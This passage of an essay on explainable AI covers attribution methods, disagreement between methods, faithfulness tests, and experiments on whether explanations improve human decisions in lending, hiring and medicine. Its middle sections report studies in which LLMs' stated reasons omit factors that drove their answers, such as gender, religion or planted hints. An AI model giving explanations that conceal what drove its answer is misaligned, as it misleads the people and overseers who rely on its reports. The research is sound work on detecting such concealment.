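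A gradient alone can mislead. Suppose the bank's word-counting classifier is given a letter that contains "overdue" six times and doesn't contain "renewed". The letter scores over 99.9 per cent, and a seventh "overdue" would hardly change that, so the gradient for the word is close to zero. Yet without any of the six, the letter would score 27 per cent.

Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank input, moving to the real text in small steps and adding up the gradient along the way:

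IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model's score, the x's are the numbers for the real text, the x′'s are the numbers for the blank input, and α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the real text). In practice, software averages the gradient over perhaps 50 steps, then adds up the results for each word's numbers. In the letter above, "overdue" gets about 73 percentage points, the whole difference between 27 and almost 100.

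The method suits text less well than images. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, but the midpoint between a blank and the word "Python" is a row of numbers that doesn't represent any word, and the network may behave oddly there. The developer must also decide what counts as blank, and a different choice can change the attributions.

### Counterfactuals and readable models

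A counterfactual method searches for the text x′ closest to the original x that would have passed:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 0.50

Deleting the career gap raises the resume's score to 0.70, and no other single deletion reaches the cut-off. Deleting "career gap" and "team lead" together gives exactly 0.50, but it changes more than necessary. Like the bank's counterfactual about "overdue", the career-gap counterfactual is more useful to an auditor than to the applicant, who would have to hide a true fact to follow it. A developer can limit the search to changes a person could honestly make, such as adding a qualification, but then there may be no small set of changes that reaches the cut-off.

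Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest counterfactuals for laypeople, who may get little from technical detail. They cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once, which is also a reason not to give anyone a SHAP list of forty words.

Models that people can understand by design need none of these methods. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. One interviewee in the study by Dhaini and colleagues, the model steward at a Canadian financial firm, had used decision trees to classify text. A generalised additive model adds up one curve per feature, for example one for years of Python and one for months out of work, and a reviewer can look at each curve. These models still have to be small enough to read, because a tree with five hundred branches is no clearer than a neural network. A purely additive model could not reproduce the eight scores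 above, because it would have to give "Python" the same value next to "team lead" as next to "career gap".

### What LLMs offer instead

An LLM can explain its answers in words. A user can ask for its reasons or read its reasoning trace, the text that many models write before they answer. Both kinds of explanation are easy to get and to read, but they may be plausible without being faithful.

Researchers also study what happens inside LLMs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it predictably changed the model's answers. Critics have since shown that such features can fail to detect the concepts they are supposed to represent. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From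 Plausible to Actionable*, add that only specialists can use this kind of work, so it may help a well-equipped validator but not a loan officer.

| Technique | Question it can answer | Whom it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one phrase | Would the score change without this? | Developer, professional user | Misses combinations |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | How does each phrase share in the difference from a blank text? | Developer, validator | Slow; easy to mistake for advice |
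| LIME | Which words matter for texts like this one? | Developer | Depends on hidden settings |
| Integrated gradients | Which words moved the score away from a blank text? | Developer with access to the network | Depends on the choice of blank |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the result? | Affected person, auditor | May suggest something impossible or dishonest |
| Readable model | How does the model treat every case? | Validator, regulator | May miss the meaning of words in context |
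| LLM's stated reasons | What can one say for this answer? | Professional user who can check the facts | May not be what drove the answer |

Averaging attributions over thousands of texts gives a validator a global view, but the average may hide a phrase that helps some applicants and harms others.

### When methods disagree

Practitioners often see explanations conflict, as they did over "Python" and the career gap. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists compared the top features, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

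The researchers turned these habits into measures, including:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Rank agreement is stricter because it counts only features that have the same position in both lists. Shapley values and one-at-a-time removal both give "Python" and "career gap" as the resume's top two phrases, but in opposite orders, so their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

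Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, a form of SHAP and integrated gradients, on a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic. They compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. Feature agreement was higher for some related methods, reaching 0.61 for one pair of gradient-based methods. The methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data, possibly because a sentence has more features than a table has columns.

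Rank agreement is a strict measure because it counts a disagreement even when two words of nearly equal influence swap places. The resume example also shows that two methods can disagree when both are correct. Few people know which method to believe when this happens. In an online study of how people resolve such conflicts, 86 per cent of the answers described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or came from people who said they had no rule. An employer could therefore choose whichever method produced the less embarrassing list and defend it as standard practice.

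*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare practitioners some confusion, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful, because two methods with the same flaw can also agree. A team would be safer writing down which question the explanation must answer, and which method and settings it will use, before anyone sees the results.

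### Deletion tests and a gender gap

Researchers commonly test the faithfulness of an attribution with two measures:

comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(highlighted words alone)

Here f is the model's confidence in the output it gave. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For simplicity, we can take the network's confidence in rejecting the resume as one minus the score, or 0.55. If the explanation highlights "career gap", deleting the phrase lowers this confidence to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.25. The phrase alone gives 0.80, so sufficiency is −0.25, and the explanation does well on both measures. If the explanation instead gave "Python" as the reason for the rejection, comprehensiveness would be −0.15, because deleting the word makes rejection more likely.

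These tests can mislead because removing words may produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, and that alone may change the score. Newer "soft" versions weaken each word in proportion to its attribution instead of removing it.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, used such measures to test whether explanations are equally good for men and women. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital", as well as criminal records rewritten as text. They had five fairly small language models classify the texts, explained the results with six attribution methods, and scored each explanation on seven measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity.

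Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4 per cent showed a statistically significant difference between the genders, and 54.8 per cent showed a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations. Differences of at least that size appeared in 59 per cent of combinations for SHAP, 57 per cent for LIME and 49 per cent for integrated gradients. Gaps were still common when the researchers trained two of the models from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs, so removing bias from the training data is not enough to prevent them.

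The headline figure probably overstates the problem for a resume ranker. Many of the tests asked the model to identify the gender in a sentence, which makes gender as influential as it can be. The gaps shrank on tasks where gender mattered less. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is also small by convention.

Even so, the finding shows a weakness in the acceptance criteria proposed earlier for the bank, which required explanations to pass a deletion test for 95 per cent of 500 letters. Suppose men wrote 400 of those letters and women wrote 100. If the explanations pass for 395 of the men's letters and 80 of the women's, the overall pass rate is still 95 per cent, but one woman in five gets a reason that fails the test. The validator should therefore calculate the pass rate for each group separately.

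### Why methods built for classifiers fit LLMs poorly

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. Suppose LIME needs 1,000 altered copies of each resume and a recruiter has 400 resumes. A small classifier that takes a hundredth of a second per copy would finish in just over an hour. An LLM that takes two seconds per copy would need more than nine days if it ran them one at a time. Integrated gradients needs fewer runs, but computing gradients through a very large network takes a lot of memory. Dhaini and colleagues conclude from their interviews that many tasks do not need an LLM, and that a smaller model would let teams keep using the established methods.

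*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared LLMs' explanations of their own answers with those from post hoc methods. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether the Marlow Timber in an article is the bank's client. The LLMs' own explanations were fluent and took little computing, but they were only weakly faithful, and their attributions often did not fit their counterfactuals. Post hoc methods were substantially more reliable but needed considerably more computing. The paper's system, Ellmer, uses the LLM's own explanation to guide a post hoc search, which kept the quality and saved time.

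Other difficulties would remain even with faster computers. A classifier returns one number, so it is clear what to explain. But an LLM may write a 200-word assessment in which every word depends on the ones before it, so someone has to decide which part to explain.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that deletion tests rely on assumptions that don't hold for LLMs. A missing comma or a second run of the same prompt can change the result. An LLM may use what it learned in training to keep predicting a sentiment after a researcher has deleted every word that expressed one. It may also refuse to answer because the altered text is unusual.

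Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that the existing tests are unsuitable. That goes somewhat too far, because a team can allow for several of these problems. If the unchanged resume scores anywhere from 0.40 to 0.50 over twenty runs, a drop of 0.05 after one deletion could be chance, but a drop in the average over another twenty runs might be meaningful. The team can also replace a phrase with a realistic alternative instead of deleting it. If the answer stays the same after the supposed reason is removed, that is a sign that the stated reason was not the real one, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

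### Do an LLM's reasons match what drove its answer?

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

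To measure faithfulness more generally, the researchers had another LLM edit one element of a question at a time, then recorded how much the answers changed and how often the explanations cited that element. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so 1 is perfect. They used 30 questions from each field and 50 responses per question.

| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical questions |
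|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The scores are imprecise because there were so few questions, and the last one could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question was about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations almost always cited her vital signs and never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answers. A doctor who checked the vital signs would have found them correct without learning what had most affected the answer. An average score also may not show which kind of unfaithfulness is present. GPT-3.5 had the best score on social bias, yet its explanations hid such bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the effect of safety training.

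Newer models' stated reasoning also leaves out factors that influenced their decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven LLMs on hiring, loans and university admissions. An LLM suggested factors that might affect the decisions and, for each one, wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers counted a factor as hidden if it changed decisions significantly but the reasoning cited it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

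In hiring, five of the seven models had a hidden preference for women, and five had one for applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. For loans, some models had a hidden preference for formal writing or good English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the flipped decisions. In its reasoning about two versions of an application with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

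The effects in hiring were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points, or 12 to 20 decisions among 400 applicants. Nobody could find effects this small by reading the explanations, even all 400. Some hidden factors may also be legitimate. A bank, for example, might defend a preference for clear writing. The method seems sound, because it found 85 per cent of the biases that the researchers secretly planted in a model.

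Models differ widely in how open their reasoning is. One factor related to race came up in 67.5 per cent of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses and 6 per cent of GPT-4.1's. Some of Grok's responses mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant, but this doesn't prove that it was irrelevant.

Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model switches to B. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Model family and training method affected the rate more than size did. In a keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only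 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. A recruiter who sees only the final answer is therefore less likely to find out about the hint than one who also reads the reasoning.

These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more fundamentally that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead the model to consider arguments that then determine its answer. This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it would not reassure an employer, because if an applicant's name determined which arguments the model considered, the name still affected the decision.

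The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Eighteen models answered questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

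gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This counts against the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that LLMs have no access to the process behind their answers.

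But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill either four men or four women. GPT-5.2 let the car go straight on into the men, citing a principle of not intervening. When the genders were swapped, so that going straight would kill the women, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations mostly involved features central to the task. In predicting income, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex and race made no difference. This is compatible with the hidden preferences that Arcuschin and colleagues found, because an explanation can be a decent guide to a model's next answer and still conceal discrimination. If religion shifts approvals by 3.7 points, for example, an explanation that ignores religion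 will still predict nearly every individual decision correctly.

LLMs can also write their own counterfactuals, which anyone can check by running the altered text through the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often proposed changes that reversed their decision. Prompting the models to base the changes on a rationale made the counterfactuals smaller and more like those a human would choose, but less faithful. A team that tunes its prompts until the explanations read well may therefore make them less faithful.

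### Does explainability cost accuracy?

The obvious alternative to such uncertain post hoc explanations is a model that needs none. As described earlier, practitioners often report that such models perform worse. The practitioners Dhaini and colleagues interviewed were less bothered by having to choose between performance and interpretability in low-stakes projects, where performance was the main requirement and explanations could be dropped.

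In a 2019 article, Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary. She also calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's income or number of late payments.

Letters and resumes do not come as meaningful features, as the two possible meanings of "overdue" in the café owner's letter showed. Rudin now allows for this. In their survey, Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible, but note that there is no known way to build an LLM that is interpretable by design. Post hoc methods are therefore often the only tools available.

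Direct evidence on text is scarce. Mohammadi and colleagues note that word-counting models struggle with context and grammar, which supports the practitioners. But Tran's interpretable job recommender performed about as well as a more complex one, and the medical coding model described earlier became more accurate when it had to write down its evidence first. None of this shows how much accuracy a bank would lose by replacing an LLM with a readable model for loan letters.

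Some of the loss may be avoidable. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a technique in which an LLM only translates a question into a formal representation, such as a short program, and ordinary software computes the answer, so the visible steps are the ones that produced the answer. The earlier suggestion that the bank extract facts from letters for an interpretable model takes the same approach.

A team can also measure the trade-off on its own task. Suppose the bank tests a neural network and a readable model on 1,000 old letters with known outcomes. The models disagree on 100 letters, and the network is right on 60 of them and the readable model on 40, which gives the network a lead of two percentage points. If the models were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6 per cent of the time. The team should read the 100 letters before it decides. If the network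 gained its lead on faxed letters, for instance, the advantage comes from a shortcut in the old data and may vanish when sound businesses start sending faxes.

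## Whether explanations help people decide

An explanation method that passes every faithfulness test still doesn't help a bank if its loan officers make the same decisions as before. Practitioners hope explanations will make users trust a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people the same advice, with explanations for only some of them.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

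*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a system's wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting its right advice. If a bank's network tells a loan officer to refuse four applicants, the officer over-relies on it by refusing any who should get a loan and under-relies on it by approving any who should not.

| What the applicant would do | Network's advice | Officer's decision | Name for the case |
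|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Refuse | Refuses | Appropriate reliance |
| Default | Refuse | Lends | Under-reliance |
| Repay | Refuse | Refuses | Over-reliance |
| Repay | Refuse | Lends | Appropriate override |

If explanations work as practitioners hope, officers who see them should follow more of the right advice, less of the wrong advice, or both.

Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether explanations help people decide, because it can rise when people just follow advice more often. Suppose the network is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and an officer without explanations follows 85 per cent of its right advice and 60 per cent of its wrong advice. She makes 68 + 8 = 76 correct decisions. If explanations make her follow both kinds of advice ten percentage points more often, she makes 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions, though she is no better at telling right advice from wrong. The same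 change lowers her accuracy when the network is usually wrong. If it refuses 100 faxed letters, mostly from sound businesses, and is right about only 20, she makes 49 correct decisions without explanations and 43 with them.

### Highlighted words and exam questions

Many early experiments could not show whether explanations improved people's judgement or just made them follow the AI. The AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so following it more often would have raised their accuracy. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent and people with AI help 75 per cent.

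Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Of the 1,626 online workers in their experiments, some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. One group worked without the AI, another saw its answer and confidence, and the remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations were words highlighted by either LIME or one of the researchers. For the LSAT, they were short arguments adapted from an exam preparation book.

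On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88 per cent. In all three tasks, no type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing the AI's answer and confidence did.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations did not have this harmful effect. Bansal and colleagues suspect the AI made such obvious mistakes there that people learned to ignore it. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than LIME's, which suggests that poor explanations were not the only problem.

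Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the LSAT results to find out what people had done wrong. They separated following the AI too often or too seldom from following it on the wrong questions:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

B is the person's actual score. R is the best possible score from choosing between the person's own answer and the AI's each time. Rᵐ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as this person does. R₀ is the score from always using the person's answer or always using the AI's, whichever is better overall.

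Suppose a loan officer and the network disagree about 100 applicants, and the network is right about 60 of them and the officer about 40. Someone who always followed the network would get 60 right, and someone who knew exactly when to follow it would get all 100. The officer follows it 70 times. If she chose the best 70 cases, she would get 90 right. Instead, she follows it in 45 cases where it is right and 25 where it is wrong, and gets only 60. Her reliance loss, from following the network too often, is 10/40, or 25 per cent. Her discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases, is 30/40, or 75 per cent. Telling her to trust the network less would solve only a small part of her problem.

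The LSAT results had the same pattern. People over-relied on the AI, but this lowered their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, which LIME and SHAP are not designed to do.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Online workers have little reason to study an explanation of a beer review. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the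 time.

Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

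Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations showed the model focusing entirely on areas unrelated to the condition. Her team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions.

This effect may not be the same size for text. A doctor can check the meaning of a highlighted sentence, whereas a marked area on an X-ray does not show her what the model found there. Mrs Hale's coder could reject heart failure as soon as she read "No sign of". But words can also hide a fault better than images can. An area outside the lungs looks wrong, while "largest customer" looks like a sensible thing for a credit model to notice. Highlighted text in the beer reviews did not help people catch the AI's mistakes. It would therefore be unwise to count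 on busy users to detect a biased text model from its explanations.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were always right, which probably encouraged trust. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows how much error a useful explanation would have to prevent.

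*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were right.

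### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 33 studies. It measures effects in standard deviations, which allow comparisons between different tasks.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
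| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Only the second figure isolates the effect of the explanations. The first includes the benefit of the advice itself, so a supplier could mislead buyers by quoting it as evidence that explanations work. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 amounts to less than one point. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which could have been due to chance, and 0.28 in those with a high risk, so weak methods probably account for some of the apparent benefit.

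Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar past cases. Individual experiments have had conflicting results for similar cases. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), they were the only explanations that improved people's performance in two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one of which used text. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no benefit from similar cases, feature attributions or both together.

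An average near zero can hide larger effects that cancel out, as in the LSAT experiment. It is also weak evidence about the three sectors. The participants in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) judged loan applications but rated their familiarity with the task at only 1.8 out of 5. In hiring, *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested three styles of explanation on 410 personnel managers in Germany, but asked about their perceptions and understanding, not whether they chose better applicants. The small experiment with recruiters described earlier did measure choices, and real explanations did not significantly improve on random ones.

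### Reasons written by LLMs

An LLM can explain its answer with an argument instead of highlighted words, which could make its mistakes easier to find. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit on LSAT questions. They gave 80 people ten questions each, chosen so that the AI answered six correctly, and showed them ChatGPT-5's answers with different kinds of support.

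| Support, with 20 people in each group | Overall accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the LLM's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The LLM's explanations raised both of the last two figures, as practitioners hope, and only the group that saw them did better than the AI alone. But its members still corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. The groups were also small, and all the questions were logic puzzles, where the reader has everything needed to check the argument.

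The benefit disappeared when Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people answered by themselves, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after they saw the answer. After they saw the explanation, it was 49 per cent, but their confidence had increased. A bank that judged explanations by how confident its officers felt could therefore wrongly conclude that the explanations improved their decisions.

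The most encouraging result among professionals comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis by itself.

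Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the LLM's errors, but their detailed results only weakly support this. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it did not, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had better advice. Both groups followed wrong diagnoses roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the time. Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94 per cent) as when it was sound (91 per cent), which suggests that they did not check the reasoning closely.

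Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the LLM's correctness. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but they point out that this removed the cases where its help mattered most. The reasoning may well have helped radiologists accept good advice, but the experiment does not show that it protected them from bad advice.

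The list of five diagnoses did worse, although doctors often reason by comparing alternatives. Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first suggestion 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

Several other experiments found that richer explanations mainly persuade. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people given neutral explanations followed predictions more often but were no more accurate. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people and found that written reasons increased over-reliance, while highlighting had no significant effect.

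In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. They chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. People who could see that the sources agreed followed the advice more, even though it was no more likely to be right. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. A loan screen that displayed "letter and account data agree" might also make a loan officer more likely to follow the AI's advice.

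People can also make worse decisions when they rely on a system too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to an LLM scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access gained little from the LLM, even though it could explain its answers at any length.

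### Evidence that people can check

Explanations seem to help most when they let people check the answer itself. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help because most describe how the AI reached an answer without making the answer easier to verify. A reader can check an argument for an LSAT answer against the question, but a list of words that raised a default score doesn't give a loan officer a way to check the score.

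Checking must also be worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The experiments varied the effort and benefits of using the explanations, which reduced over-reliance in some conditions. By this account, the analyst who reads about Marlow Timber will check a highlighted sentence if that takes ten seconds, but will not check a forty-word SHAP list.

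People also seem to prefer evidence to explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to use an LLM's verdict on a claim or ask for more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict, and most said these were the most useful information, whether the LLM was right or wrong. Those who also saw a written explanation used the documents less often. An LLM's summary could therefore discourage an analyst from reading the article it summarizes.

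*PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced over-reliance on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues, discussing what appears to be the same line of research, caution that people opened the linked sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, and that the researchers had made sure the sources were good. The benefit may have come partly from seeing a reputable name, so an LLM could mislead people by citing a respected journal for a claim the journal does not support.

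Another approach makes people reach their own answer before they see the AI's. Mishra and colleagues note that this reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out a further difficulty with LLMs, whose output may be partly right or a matter of opinion. A credit officer who accepts a loan memo with nine correct statements and one false one has relied on it both appropriately and too much.

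### The case for testing instead

Some writers conclude that medicine should not demand explanations at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that a heat map may show which part of the input affected a model's output but not whether that part contained a good reason for it. Doctors fill this gap with their own guesses and tend to assume that the model used the features they would have looked for. The explanation may also misrepresent how the model produced its output, so the doctor must judge two uncertain outputs instead of one. Doctors want to know whether the advice is reliable, and developers can measure that directly by testing the model on new patients, including patients at other hospitals.

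London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, compares AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully knowing why it steadies patients' moods. Doctors have also adopted treatments because a convincing theory supported them, then found that they did not work. London therefore thinks that doctors should judge a system by careful tests of its accuracy in a particular use. If a hospital insists on a less accurate model because people can understand it, patients' health may suffer. The Financial Stability Institute's paper made a similar case for accepting opaque models that clearly perform better.

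The experiments support much of this. Clinicians did not recognise the biased model from its explanations, but a developer might have caught the bias before release by comparing the model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses for different groups of patients. Jabbour herself called for careful validation to find such bias before anyone uses a model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives doctors seven questions to ask about an AI tool, such as whether its developers studied similar patients and what happens when it is wrong, but none is about the reasons for an individual output.

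Testing protects patients mainly by keeping hospitals from using bad models, because telling users the test results is not enough to ensure that they decide well. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people knew that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, yet they were right only 50 per cent of the time after seeing its answers.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug stays the same after its trial, but a supplier may update a model every few months. Testing requires a known right answer. Hospitals can often get one by confirming a diagnosis, but lenders and recruiters often lack one, so the argument is weaker in finance and hiring than in medicine.

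### What a test result leaves out

A refused applicant cannot learn from a test result what to contest. Suppose a bank somehow knew that nine in ten of its refusals were correct. The café owner would learn that one in ten refused applicants deserved a loan, but not that the network had mistaken her customers' debts for her own. She needs the reason for her refusal, or at least the data, to show that it was wrong. Neither Ghassemi and colleagues nor London discusses loans, and this reply does not contradict their view of what keeps patients safe.

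Developers also cannot tell from a poor test result what to repair. Suppose the readmission model is accurate at the hospital that built it, but at another hospital only 15 of every 100 patients with a score of 30 per cent are readmitted. If an attribution points to the letterhead on the notes, the developers can remove the letterhead and repeat the test. The explanation does not have to be perfectly faithful to be useful, because the new test will show whether the repair worked. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use of explanations.

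Whether explanations help is less clear when a patient differs from everyone in the tests. Suppose a patient on dialysis gets a high readmission score, and the supplier tested the software on no such patients. If the software shows that creatinine raised the score, the doctor can discount the score, because creatinine is normally high in people on dialysis. But she will do this only if the explanation is faithful and she stops to think about it. Many clinicians in Jabbour's experiment missed a more obvious warning. A plain message that the tests included no dialysis patients would be safer, though explanations are still worth having for unusual cases that nobody thought to list.

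### Which of the four purposes survive

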